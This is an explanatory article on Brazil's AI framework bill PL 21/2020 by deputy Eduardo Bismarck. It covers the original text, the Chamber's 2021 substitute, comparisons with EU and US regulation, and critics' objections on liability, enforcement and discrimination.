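# Eduardo Bismarck and PL 21/2020, Brazil's first AI framework bill

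## Who is Eduardo Bismarck, and what did his 2020 bill propose?

Eduardo Bismarck (born 14 November 1981) is a federal deputy from Ceará, a state on Brazil's north-east coast. He is the author of PL 21/2020, a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) to give Brazil a general law on artificial intelligence. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the bill's introduction to 4 February 2020. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed a rewritten version in September 2021, but the bill lapsed in the Senate in December 2024, when senators approved their own text. PL 21/2020 was the first AI bill that either house passed, although two Senate bills from 2019 are older.

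Bismarck won his seat in 2018 for the PDT (Partido Democrático Trabalhista), a centre-left party, and took office on 1 February 2019, so the bill dates from the start of his second year in the Chamber. He won a second term in 2022. During that term he also ran Ceará's tourism department, because Brazil's constitution lets deputies take leave to serve as state secretaries without giving up their seats. The list of office-holders accompanying Governo do Ceará's *Lei Nº19.378, de 14 de julho de 2025* (2025) includes him as tourism secretary, and he still appears in that post in a decree of 5 February 2026 (Governo do Ceará, 2026). Electoral law requires state secretaries who want to run for Congress to step down six months before the vote, so he would have had to leave by early April 2026 to run that year.

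He had changed parties by then or did so soon after. Senate records from April 2024 still list him in the PDT, but he ran for the Green Party (Partido Verde, PV) in the election of 4 October 2026 and lost. He was one of six sitting deputies from Ceará to lose, according to Diário do Nordeste's *De Mauro Filho a Priscila Costa, veja quem são os deputados federais* (2026). The Greens ran on a joint list with the larger Workers' Party, which took all three seats the list won. Bismarck's term ends on 31 January 2027.

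### How a bill moves through Congress

A deputy's bill starts in the Chamber, where it goes to one or more committees. In each, a rapporteur (*relator*), who is another deputy, studies the bill and recommends approval, rejection or changes. The rapporteur can also propose a substitute (*substitutivo*), which replaces the whole text. If the house adopts it, the bill still keeps its original number and its author's name. Deputies can also vote to put a bill under the urgency procedure, which lets it reach the floor before the committees have finished. Once the Chamber passes a bill, the Senate reviews it. If the Senate approves the bill unchanged, it goes to the president to sign or veto. If the Senate rejects the bill, it goes no further. If the Senate amends it, the Chamber decides whether to accept the amendments. A senator's bill starts in the Senate, and the Chamber reviews it.

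PL 21/2020 reached the Chamber's committee on science, technology and communications on 12 February 2020, according to *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* by the labour judge Oscar Krost. Luisa Canziani became the bill's rapporteur, and the Chamber passed her substitute text on 29 September 2021. The Rio Times reported the vote as the passage of "Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's bill", which is correct but easy to misread, because the text Bismarck wrote is different from the one the Chamber passed.

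### The reasons Bismarck gave

In the written justification attached to his bill, as Krost summarises it, Bismarck argued that AI "is transforming societies, economic sectors and the world of work" and that its spread was inevitable. He described AI as computer programs or machines that can do tasks that normally require human intelligence. He committed himself to a people-centred approach aimed at innovation, productivity, sustainability and well-being, and he pointed to the need for training and for data protection under the LGPD (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados), Brazil's 2018 general data protection law.

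His other argument was that Brazil had already made an international commitment. In the first half of 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, had issued principles for the responsible stewardship of AI, and 42 countries had signed up to them, including Brazil, which is not an OECD member. Signing up is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Bismarck proposed to put much the same content into a Brazilian statute. On Krost's account, the case for legislating early rested on this commitment and on the view that AI was coming anyway, and no example of harm in Brazil prompted it.

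Bismarck drew on both halves of the OECD's 2019 recommendation, often phrase by phrase. The recommendation consists of five principles for those who build and run AI systems and five policies for governments.

### The original text

Data Privacy Brasil (2021), a data protection research and training organisation, reprinted the sixteen articles of the original bill in an annex to the comments it sent to the Chamber's science committee.

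Under Article 1, the bill would establish principles, rights, duties and "governance instruments" for the use of AI in Brazil, covering every level of government, companies, individuals and entities without legal personality. Krost noted that foreign companies weren't mentioned, and asked whether Bismarck meant to treat them like Brazilian ones or had forgotten them.

Article 2 defined an AI system as one "based on a computational process" that can, for a set of human-defined objectives, make predictions and recommendations or take decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The wording is almost identical to the OECD's 2019 definition, and the bill's stages of a system's life cycle, from planning and data collection to operation and monitoring, also follow the OECD.

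In the bill, "AI agent" (*agente de inteligência artificial*) means a person or organisation, never a piece of software, so it is the term most likely to confuse a reader in 2026. Development agents take part in designing, building, testing or deploying a system, or in gathering its data. Operation agents run and monitor it. If a company trains a diagnostic tool and a hospital uses it on patients, the company is a development agent and the hospital an operation agent. If the hospital also deploys the tool, it is presumably both, because the bill counts deployment as development. The patients are "interested parties", a term that covers everyone a system involves or affects, directly or indirectly.

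Articles 3 to 6 contain values and aims, and FGV (2022), a Brazilian university and research foundation, classed them in its technical note on the bill as an "ethical frame". Under Article 3, anyone interpreting the law would have had to bear in mind AI's importance for innovation, competitiveness, sustainable and inclusive growth, and human and social development. Article 4 listed the foundations for using AI in Brazil:

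- technological development and innovation;
- free enterprise and free competition;
- human rights and democratic values;
- equality, non-discrimination, plurality and labour rights;
- privacy and data protection.

Krost traced nearly all of these to passages already in the constitution. He also observed that some of them, such as free enterprise and labour rights, regularly conflict in real cases, and the article set no order of priority among them.

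The objectives in Article 5 were for AI to promote ethical research "free of prejudice", competitiveness and productivity, better public services, inclusive growth, and lower inequality between social groups and regions. Bismarck added two aims that match OECD policies for governments: preparing workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperating internationally on knowledge and technical standards.

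The six principles of Article 6 are where the borrowing is easiest to see.

| OECD principle (2019) | Principle in Article 6 | Content in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Purpose | Seek results that benefit people and the planet, extend human capacities and reduce inequality |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Human-centredness | Respect dignity, privacy, personal data and labour rights |
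| Human-centred values and fairness | Non-discrimination | No use of systems for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive ends |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Be open about how systems work and are used, within the limits of trade secrets, and make people aware that they are dealing with one, including at work |
| Robustness, security and safety | Security | Take technical and administrative measures, in line with international standards, to manage risk and keep decisions traceable |
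| Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | AI agents show that they follow the rules and have adopted effective measures |

Bismarck split one OECD principle in two and took the wording for the half on discrimination from the LGPD, which bars processing personal data for "discriminatory, unlawful or abusive" ends. Much of the bill similarly expresses OECD ideas in the vocabulary of Brazilian data protection law.

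### Rights, duties and what stood behind them

Article 7 let interested parties demand to know which institution was responsible for a system. They could also demand clear information about any use of their sensitive data, a legal category that includes health, race and religion, and, as far as trade secrets allowed, about the criteria and procedures of a system that affected them adversely. They could make these requests at any time, to the responsible institution or to the other AI agents. The bill created no new right to contest a decision, but it left intact Article 20 of the LGPD, which already lets people ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. Article 8 confirmed that people could defend their interests in court, individually or collectively.

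Article 9 held the real obligations, and they fell on AI agents. An agent had to:

- disclose publicly which institution was responsible for establishing the system;
- supply the information about criteria and procedures that Article 7 promised;
- make sure that the system's data complied with the LGPD;
- deploy a system only after an adequate assessment of its objectives, benefits and risks at each phase, and, if responsible for establishing it, shut it down once human control was no longer possible;
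- answer, "as the law provides", for the decisions the system took;
- protect the system continuously against cyberattack.

The shutdown duty is striking for a bill of early 2020. It is the bill's only provision on systems that people can no longer control, but it gives no test for when control is lost. The duty to answer for decisions is weaker than it looks, because the phrase "as the law provides" refers to existing law. Krost pointed out that that law already holds manufacturers and some others strictly liable, so an injured person must prove the harm and its cause, but not fault. The bill's original text neither extended that rule to AI nor narrowed it.

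Public bodies could also act as AI agents, and Article 11 applied the same rules to them as to private ones. Articles 12, 14 and 15 also required government to ease the adoption of AI in public services to improve efficiency and lower costs, to include training in the responsible use of AI at every level of education, and to draw up studies and good practices with AI agents, business and civil society. These were formally duties, but they were so general that it is hard to picture a court finding a government in breach of one. Article 10's guidelines for government included investment in research, a preference for open technologies, and governance with representatives from government, business, civil society and academia. Krost remarked that workers had no representatives of their own, although the bill referred to labour rights more than once.

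Article 2 defined the AI impact report as documentation, written by AI agents, that describes a system's life cycle and the safeguards for managing its risks, including risks to security and privacy. This too was modeled on the LGPD, which has a similar report for personal data. But no article routinely required anyone to write one. Article 9 required an assessment before deployment but did not specify a document. Article 13 allowed federal, state and municipal governments to request publication of a report if they could justify the need, and to recommend standards and good practices. The bill stated no consequence for a company that declined.

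The bill's original text contained no fines or other penalties, so it would not have punished a company that ignored Article 9. FGV devoted part of its note to this gap. The text also named no authority to supervise AI agents. An injured person could sue, and a breach of the data rules could bring penalties under the LGPD, but compliance otherwise depended on goodwill and the courts. Krost worried that such an abstract law might end up as "mere recommendation". Article 16 would have brought the whole law into force thirty days after publication. Companies had about two years to prepare for the LGPD, so allowing a month for AI suggests that Bismarck did not expect the law to require much immediate change.

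### What Bismarck has said about AI since

After the bill's justification of February 2020, Bismarck's fullest public statement on AI appears to be a short speech to the Senate's temporary committee on AI on 24 April 2024, recorded verbatim in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). He said he was glad to see Congress debating the subject, and quoted the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, as calling it the most important topic in Brazil and the world.

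Bismarck mainly hoped to see AI developed in Brazil. He wanted "fertile ground" for it, and wanted Brazilians to do the work in universities and Brazilian companies. He said the large technology companies "know no borders", but needed legal certainty to invest in Brazil. He spoke of a new industrial revolution that would be "a very beautiful moment", and hoped Brazil's rules would become an example to the world. He also asked twice that the law put humanity and the defence of the human being first, which is the principle of human-centredness in Article 6.

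Bismarck named no specific harm in his speech, although Carlos Viana, the senator chairing the meeting, had opened it by talking about privacy, prejudice and discrimination. Bismarck treated the big foreign companies mainly as investors whom Brazil should attract. The little concern he expressed was economic: without clear rules, investment might go elsewhere, and Brazilians might have little part in building the technology.

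The committee had met to hear its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, present a preliminary text on ten bills. The minutes (Senado Federal, 2024) list PL 21/2020 and the Senate's own bill, PL 2338/2023, among the ten, and give 8 May as the deadline for suggestions. Bismarck offered to help deepen the debate from the Chamber's side, but did not endorse or criticise any clause of PL 2338/2023, and he seems to have made no other public comment for or against it. He called Canziani the rapporteur of "our bill" and did not distance himself from her rewriting of his text.

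## What did the Chamber pass in 2021, and how light was it by foreign standards?

The substitute that the Chamber passed has ten articles, down from sixteen in Bismarck's original text. It placed few duties on companies and set no penalties, and its firmest wording limited what regulators could do. That made it far lighter than the law the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, and fairly close to US federal practice.

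### From the committee to the floor

In mid-2021 PL 21/2020 was still before the Chamber's science and technology committee. On 6 July the Chamber put it under the urgency procedure, and twelve weeks later it voted on the bill itself. Digital Policy Alert mistakenly lists 6 July as the date the Chamber approved the bill. The official summary of that day's sitting, Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021), records party leaders telling their members how to vote on the urgency request.

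The committee held a public hearing on 8 July, two days after it lost control of the timetable. Researchers and industry bodies there urged Congress to be cautious about regulating AI, according to ABES, the Brazilian software companies' association. FGV's technical note, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (Salomão, Leme et al., 2022), objected to the urgency procedure itself. It argued that Brazil did not yet have even a minimal consensus on the subject, and asked for more hearings, public consultations and a working group. It also pointed out that the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions before publishing its proposal.

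Canziani presented her substitute on 28 September, the day before the vote. That date comes from ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), in which fifteen organisations, most of them business associations, urged deputies to pass the substitute. The subject had been before the Chamber for over a year and a half, but deputies had very little time to read this version.

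On 29 September, Leo de Brito, speaking for the Workers' Party (PT), first argued for postponing the debate by one session and said the text needed adjustments. He later withdrew the PT's delaying motions, and the party voted in favour. Bismarck spoke for the PDT just before the main vote. The official summary, Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021), records that he congratulated Canziani, thanked de Brito and asked deputies to approve the text. After the vote he also thanked Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who had co-written the FGV note asking Congress not to rush.

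The substitute passed by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021). The left-wing PSOL was the only party to oppose it. PSOL had elected ten deputies in 2018, so some of the 15 must have broken with their parties. PSOL's leader, Talíria Petrone, objected mainly to the process. She accepted that the text had improved, but wanted more hearings and a debate as long as the one before Brazil's 2014 internet law, so that gaps wouldn't "surprise us later on", The Rio Times reported.

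Deputies then rejected two PT amendments. One would have brought back a stronger version of the impact report in Bismarck's bill, requiring an impact study before anyone developed a high-risk AI project and a public report of the results. The news site Congresso em Foco described the other as a way for users to help prevent discrimination by AI programs, while TozziniFreire described it as diversity measures in public administration.

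### Canziani's case for the text

Canziani, a lawyer from the southern state of Paraná, told the Chamber that she had gathered the best of international experience, taking risk-based management from the European Union and the concept of AI from the OECD. She also warned that failing to pass the bill that day would discourage investment in technology, but the remarks Congresso em Foco reported include no figures or examples.

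Her other argument was that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The Rio Times reports that she wanted a "principled law", but she almost certainly meant a principles-based one. She used the Portuguese word for that, *principiológica*, when she looked back on the text in Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025). She also said there that the Chamber had written it in a period of transition, before ChatGPT and before generative AI was part of the discussion.

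### The ten articles

Article 1 of the substitute shows the change of approach. Its stated purpose is to establish foundations and principles for AI and guidelines for government, and it no longer includes the rights and duties named in Bismarck's first article.

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that pursues human-defined objectives and can "learn to perceive and interpret the external environment" and interact with it, making predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The techniques it lists are machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical and optimisation methods. The list closely matches an annex to the European Commission's proposal. But the article excludes automation that only follows predefined parameters and cannot learn. Many logic-based systems apply rules that a programmer wrote in advance, so the same program could fit both the list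 and the exclusion.

Articles 3 and 4 contain six objectives and fifteen foundations. Many repeat those in Bismarck's original bill, such as free enterprise, human rights and data protection. The new ones include a competitive place for Brazil in global value chains, national defence, the "freedom of business models" and encouragement of self-regulation. Companies could write codes of conduct, which "may serve as indicative elements of compliance", so a company accused of ignoring the law could cite its industry's code as evidence in its favour.

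The substitute's wording is softest in Article 5, which sets out eight principles. Bismarck's bill ruled out using AI for discriminatory ends, while the substitute calls for "mitigation of the possibility" of such use. In the English version of the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), a separate principle on neutrality consists only of "recommendations" that AI developers and operators identify and mitigate unlawful biases, which other statutes already prohibit. IRIS's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), a submission by a Brazilian internet research institute, found that these two principles had notably little legal force and no stated consequences for violations.

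The security principle was similarly flexible. It called for measures to manage risk throughout a system's life, with allowance for what was reasonable, available and economically viable. The principle of responsible innovation came closer to a duty, because it required AI developers and operators to document their internal management process and take responsibility for results, within the limits of their role. No article required them to show those documents to anyone routinely.

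The transparency principle is the strongest of the eight, because it uses the word "right". People would have a right to clear information in three situations:

- when they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot;
- about who is responsible for operating a system;
- about the general criteria a system follows, if it poses a relevant risk to fundamental rights.

All three are limited by trade secrets and by exceptions in other laws. The last principle, on data, directly benefits developers by providing that training AI on copyrighted works doesn't infringe copyright unless it affects the owner's normal exploitation of the work. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* noted that Brazil's copyright law had no such exception.

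Article 6 turns to government, and the wording hardens. Public authorities "shall" observe six guidelines when they regulate AI. The sixth concerns liability for harm, which became the most disputed clause in the bill. The other five are:

- **Subsidiary intervention:** authorities make specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law.
- **Sectoral action:** the body already responsible for a field, such as health or banking, regulates AI in that field.
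- **Risk-based management:** rules must be proportional to the concrete risks of each system and their probability.
- **Public participation:** authorities base rules on evidence and hold a public consultation first.
- **Regulatory impact analysis:** authorities study the likely effects of a rule before adopting it.

Under the guideline on risk, regulators must also always compare a system's risks with its social and economic benefits, and with the risks of similar systems that don't use AI. If a hospital's diagnostic tool missed one tumour in twenty, for example, the regulator would have to ask how many the older method missed. This is a sensible question, but the regulator who wants a rule has to answer it, and the company doesn't have to prove anything before it sells the tool. If authorities find a high risk, a term the substitute doesn't define, they "may" request information about the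 company's safety measures, again subject to trade secrecy.

Article 7 contains guidelines for promoting AI, including research investment, worker training, regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials under relaxed rules) and international cooperation. Under Article 8, sector bodies apply Articles 6 and 7, following regulations from the federal executive. Those bodies must monitor how companies manage risk, establish "rights, duties, and responsibilities", and recognise self-regulatory institutions. Binding duties could therefore have followed later, which is the best reply to the charge that the substitute was empty. But any such duty would first have had to pass the tests in Article 6.

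Article 9 would have reserved lawmaking on AI to the federal level, keeping states and cities from writing their own rules. The law would have taken effect ninety days after publication, under Article 10.

### What survived from Bismarck's text

| Subject | Original text | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No use for discriminatory ends | Mitigate the possibility of such use | Softened |
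| Who is responsible for a system | Right to know, and a duty to publish it | Right to know who operates it | Partly kept |
| How a system reaches its results | Criteria and procedures, for people it affects adversely | General criteria, where there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights | Softened |
| Assessment before deployment | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Shutdown when human control is lost | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
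| AI impact report | Governments could request publication | Authorities may request safety information in high-risk cases | Dropped |
| Labour rights | Among the foundations and principles | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Training on copyrighted works | Not mentioned | Allowed within limits | Added |
| Limits on new AI regulation | None | Necessity test, consultation and impact analysis | Added |

The substitute dropped Bismarck's separate articles on rights and duties. It kept parts of the rights inside the transparency principle and made the notice that a person is talking to an AI more explicit, but it kept less of the duties. The original text already lacked penalties, so the practical loss is smaller than it appears in the table. Still, under the original, an injured person could at least have told a court that a company had skipped a required assessment. That argument would have been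 much harder to make under the substitute.

### The European and American approaches

The European Commission published its proposal for an AI law on 21 April 2021, five months before the Chamber voted. The proposal sorted AI uses by risk and banned a few outright, such as social scoring by public authorities and systems that manipulate people subliminally in ways likely to harm them. It set detailed duties for companies that supplied or used AI for purposes it listed as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Most other AI faced light transparency rules or none.

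Companies could be fined for breaching these duties, and Salomão and colleagues quoted the whole article on penalties to show what the Brazilian bill lacked. A company that used a banned practice or broke the rules on data quality could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The ceiling was €20 million or 4% for most other breaches, and €10 million or 2% for giving authorities false information.

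Canziani's claim to have borrowed risk-based management from the EU is only partly right. The substitute includes the phrase and the idea of proportionality, but the European proposal itself set out which uses were high-risk and what companies had to do about them. The substitute left both decisions to Brazilian regulators and discouraged them from acting unless necessary.

Article 6 has more in common with US federal policy. In a November 2020 memorandum on AI in the private sector, the White House budget office told federal agencies to avoid needlessly hampering innovation, invite public participation, weigh benefits against costs, and compare AI's risks with those of the systems it would replace. The memorandum created no duties for companies. Agencies were to rely mainly on the laws they already enforced, such as those on medical devices, consumer protection and employment.

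The substitute went further than the Americans in restraining regulation in two ways. A president can withdraw a White House memorandum at any time, but the Brazilian guidelines would have been in a statute, which only Brazil's Congress could change. Article 9 would also have ruled out state AI laws of the kind that US states could pass. Since January 2020, for instance, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews.

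### A test case: software that screens job applicants

Suppose a company buys software that scores CVs and has been trained on the company's past hiring decisions. The software passes 50% of the men who apply and 30% of similarly qualified women.

The European proposal classed this use as high-risk. Before selling the software, the supplier would have to set up a risk management system, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the software so that a person could oversee it. The supplier would then have to assess its own compliance and register the product in a public EU database. It could face the highest tier of fines for poor training data. The employer would have to follow the instructions, monitor the software and keep its logs. The proposal gave rejected applicants no right to an explanation and no way to complain, so they would have to rely on EU data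 protection and equality law.

US federal law required no assessment or registration before sale. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring practices that disproportionately exclude women, even if the employer didn't intend it. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a group's pass rate is generally evidence of such an effect if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is three-fifths of the men's, so the employer would probably have to show that the software's criteria were job-related and necessary. If it couldn't, the applicant or the federal employment commission could win in court.

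The substitute would cover the software only if it counted as AI. A program trained on past decisions probably would, but a fixed keyword filter probably wouldn't, even if it excluded just as many women. The substitute would recommend that the supplier look for unlawful bias and require it to document its internal management, but wouldn't require it to test the software before selling it. A rejected applicant could ask for the general criteria, which is more than the European proposal offered, but might learn little if the supplier invoked trade secrets. It's unclear which sector body would be in charge, since companies in every sector hire people. The labour ministry is the most likely candidate, and it could make specific rules only if existing law was insufficient.

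Existing Brazilian law would have mattered more than the substitute. A 1995 statute prohibits discrimination in hiring, and the LGPD lets applicants request a review of a fully automated decision. ABES and its co-signatories relied on such protections when they argued that Brazil needed no new authority or specific penalties for AI. The American approach rests on a similar argument, but US law already had a numerical test for biased selection and a federal agency for employment discrimination. Bismarck's original text would at least have added an assessment before the employer used the software.

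The European proposal became law in 2024 as the AI Act, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Like the proposal, the Act treats hiring software as high-risk, and it adds a right to an explanation for applicants. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The United States still has no general federal AI law. Title VII still covers hiring software, but an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintended discrimination.

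## What were the objections to the bill, and how were they answered?

Critics of PL 21/2020 argued that it would make it harder to win compensation, was too weak, passed the Chamber too quickly and treated discrimination too lightly. Some were writing about Bismarck's original text and others about the substitute. The difference matters most for liability, because the original text left existing law unchanged, while the substitute added a new rule.

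### The liability clause

The rule is in item VI of Article 6, the last of the substitute's six guidelines for regulators. In the Chamber of Deputies' English version, the rules on liability for those who develop and operate AI systems "shall be based on subjective liability", "unless otherwise provided for in Law". Subjective liability is the Brazilian term for fault-based liability, under which the injured person must show that the defendant was negligent or acted with intent. The rules must also take into account the developers' and operators' "effective participation", the specific harm, and how they can show compliance through "reasonable efforts consistent with international standards and best market practices".

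The same article makes two exceptions. In consumer relations, agents must repair harm regardless of fault, as the Consumer Protection Code already requires, but only "within the limit of their effective participation in the harmful event". Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, are liable for harm that people acting for them cause to third parties. The victim doesn't have to prove fault, but the body or company can recover the money from the individual responsible if that person was at fault. This repeats a rule in the constitution.

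Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta report in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2024) that civil law scholars criticised the clause in an open letter in 2021. Members of the Rights in Network Coalition, an alliance of Brazilian digital rights groups, also criticised it, according to *Promoting irresponsible AI*, a commentary on the website of the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung.

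Two law professors made the fullest legal case against it before the commission of jurists that the Senate appointed in 2022 to draft a replacement (transcript in Senado Federal, *Reunião 13/05/2022*, 2022). Anderson Schreiber, of Rio de Janeiro's state university, saw little point in a statute that merely declares a preference for one kind of liability, since a later statute would have to spell out the rule anyway. He said that if Brazilian law favored any kind of liability here, it was strict liability, because Article 927 of the Civil Code applies it to activities that create unusual risk for others. He also thought any single rule for AI would be a mistake, much like a single rule for every medical technique.

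Caitlin Mulholland, of the Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, largely agreed. She called the bill's preference for fault-based liability "quite mistaken", because victims would have to prove negligence in systems they might be unable to understand. She wanted courts to apply Article 927. As alternatives, she mentioned compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and ring-fenced assets, and found insurance the most suitable of the three. Fernandes (2022) responded to the hearings in *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva*, calling the choice between fault-based and strict liability a false dichotomy.

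The best reply to Schreiber and Mulholland is the phrase "unless otherwise provided for in Law". Article 927 is itself a law, so a court could have kept risky AI under strict liability, and the clause would then have changed little. But a court could also have concluded that Congress, by making fault the default for AI in particular, had decided that AI was not inherently risky. IRIS's submission to the commission, *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, called the provisions "at once inconsistent and harmful", partly because they offered guidelines for future rules while also setting a rule of their own.

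### One wrong match, two lawsuits

Suppose a company sells software that compares people's faces with photos of known fraudsters. Ana's bank uses the software, which wrongly matches her with one of them. The bank freezes her account, and this costs her 10,000 reais.

As a customer, Ana must show that she lost the money and that the wrong match caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless. Under the Consumer Code, the bank avoids liability only if it proves that its service had no defect, or that Ana or someone else was solely to blame.

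Now suppose that Ana applies for a job, and the employer runs her photo through the same software and rejects her. She must still show harm and its cause, but under the default in item VI she must also show negligence or intent. The software company may have trained the system on poor data or set the threshold for a match too low, or the employer may have ignored an instruction to check every match by hand. The defendants hold the evidence of any such failure, and the substitute let companies invoke trade secrets when people asked how a system worked. Companies could also cite their industry's code of conduct as evidence of care.

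Full access to the software might not help Ana much. A face-matching system relies on millions of numerical values learned from data, and even its engineers may be unable to explain why it confused her with someone else. A wrong match can also occur without anyone having made a mistake. If carefully built software wrongly flags one person in 1,000, and employers use it on 200,000 applicants, it will flag about 200 innocent people. They might all go uncompensated under fault-based liability, while strict liability would give a claim to everyone who could show harm. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary argues that harm from an algorithm's normal operation should also qualify for compensation.

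Courts could have softened the rule. The LGPD lets judges shift the burden of proof to the defendant in data cases, and a photo used to identify someone is personal data. Consumer law also protects some bystanders injured by a defective service, so Ana's lawyer might have argued that she counted as a consumer.

Even as a bank customer, Ana could have found it harder to collect compensation because of the words "effective participation". Under the Consumer Code, companies that contribute to a harm generally share liability for all of it. Ana could collect the full 10,000 reais from the bank, which could then recover part of it from the software company. Under the substitute, the bank might argue that it was only 30% responsible and owed her 3,000. She would have to pursue the software company for the other 7,000, possibly abroad, and would lose that money if the company had gone bankrupt.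 Silva and colleagues defended the existing arrangement, in which the victim gets paid promptly and the companies argue about their shares afterwards.

The bank's argument might well have failed, because the same sentence of the substitute applies the Consumer Code's terms to consumer claims. But Ana would still have needed a court ruling on a point the code had already settled.

If the police wrongly arrested someone because of face recognition, the exception for public bodies would apply, and the victim could sue the state without proving fault. This weakens a common example used against the clause. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary, such victims would face an enormous burden in seeking compensation, but they would face it only if they sued the company that made the software.

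### Principles without enforcement

The complaint that the bill lacked force began with Bismarck's original text, which Data Privacy Brasil found too reliant on principles and too short of coercive power. The organisation thought principles were useful while regulators gained experience, especially with systems whose workings nobody can trace, but it wanted firmer duties alongside them. It asked for a defined procedure for the AI impact report, with public participation and attention to rights beyond privacy. It noted that the LGPD had created a similar report without a clear procedure, which led to legal uncertainty. It also wanted public bodies to consult affected people before buying AI, and audits to take precedence over trade secrets once a public body had adopted a system.

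In the FGV note, Salomão and colleagues read the same text differently, arguing that its principles and duties were legally binding and that the state could enforce them. They objected that the text set no penalties and didn't clearly assign responsibility. The two views are compatible. A court could have ordered a company to carry out the assessment required by Article 9, but a company that expected no fine had little reason to do so before somebody sued.

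The objection is stronger against the substitute, which dropped most of those duties. Silva and colleagues found no inspection mechanism in it and warned that voluntary codes could discourage compliance without binding rules alongside them. They also criticised the lack of a right to have decisions reviewed. When an official approves a program's recommendation, the decision arguably falls outside the LGPD's right to a review, so they wanted human review in those cases too.

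ICNL's *Brazil's Draft Laws on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an analysis by a non-profit law centre in Washington, concentrated on the substitute's approach to risk. Regulators were supposed to act in proportion to risk, but the text gave them almost no factors for judging it. ICNL suggested several, including the degree of human control, the number of people affected, the severity of the harm and how easy it is to detect and repair. It argued that without such factors, authorities would decide case by case and probably inconsistently. It also pointed out that the bill assigned liability to "agents" without defining them. Bismarck's original text had defined AI agents, but the substitute removed the definition.

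The critics disagreed about whether the law should cover systems that cannot learn. The choice would determine whether the law applied when a program with fixed rules harmed someone. Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira (2022), in *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei*, wrote for an AI ethics society and two graduate programmes at a Catholic university in southern Brazil. They objected to excluding these systems because that would leave out the chess computer Deep Blue and some autonomous weapons. Silva and colleagues thought the exclusion was correct.

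Supporters could reply that the substitute was never meant to work alone. Under Article 8, sector regulators were to establish duties, and existing statutes already had penalties. Under the LGPD, for example, a company can be fined up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation. But those fines punish breaches of data protection rules, and an AI system that misjudges the safety of a bridge may not process any personal data. The objection is correct about the text itself, which contains no penalties, no new supervisor and few rights that a person could enforce. Nobody can know how many duties the regulators would have added.

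An article in Migalhas, a Brazilian legal publication, welcomed PL 21/2020 as an important initiative at a time when self-regulation by companies was losing credibility. But the bill's substitute text encouraged self-regulation.

### Haste

When FGV objected to the urgency procedure, it cited a European consultation as a model. That consultation drew responses from 352 businesses and business associations, 406 citizens, 152 academic institutions, 73 public authorities and 160 civil society organisations. Sarlet and colleagues recalled that the main worry while the bill was in the Chamber was the lack of a broad debate with academics and civil society.

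The Chamber did hear from some of them. Canziani became rapporteur in March 2021 and in May asked for public hearings, as Figueira and colleagues recount. She invited academics from three universities, along with business groups such as Brasscom and the Brazilian Chamber of the Digital Economy. Bruno Bioni, founder of Data Privacy Brasil, also spoke at a committee hearing. But Soraya Santos, a deputy from Rio de Janeiro, had requested urgency in May, before the July hearing. Nobody at that hearing could comment on Canziani's substitute, because she didn't present it until late September.

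The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary goes further and says that the debate ignored experts and civil society. The outcome gives that charge some support. Data Privacy Brasil asked for a stronger impact report, but the substitute removed the report. FGV asked for penalties, but the substitute had none. Deputies may have considered this advice, but they didn't follow it.

The best answer to the charge of haste is that the Senate reviewed the bill slowly after the Chamber of Deputies had passed it quickly. Sarlet and colleagues gave the Senate credit for appointing the jurists' commission. The Rights in Network Coalition was less satisfied, and pointed out that the commission had no black or indigenous members.

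Business groups later made the same complaint about the other side's bill, PL 2338/2023, the successor to PL 21/2020. The *Carta Aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial* (2023) expressed concern that the Senate was speeding up the bill. ABES, which had urged deputies to pass the substitute the day after Canziani presented it, hosts the letter on its website.

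### Neutrality and racism

The substitute only recommended a "search for neutrality" as a safeguard against biased systems. Silva and colleagues argued that a country with Brazil's record of racism shouldn't leave doubt about whether companies had a duty to guard against bias, and that the bill should have mentioned racism explicitly. They cited a January 2022 news report that a facial recognition system in Ceará, Bismarck's state, had included a photo of the American actor Michael B. Jordan among the suspects in a massacre.

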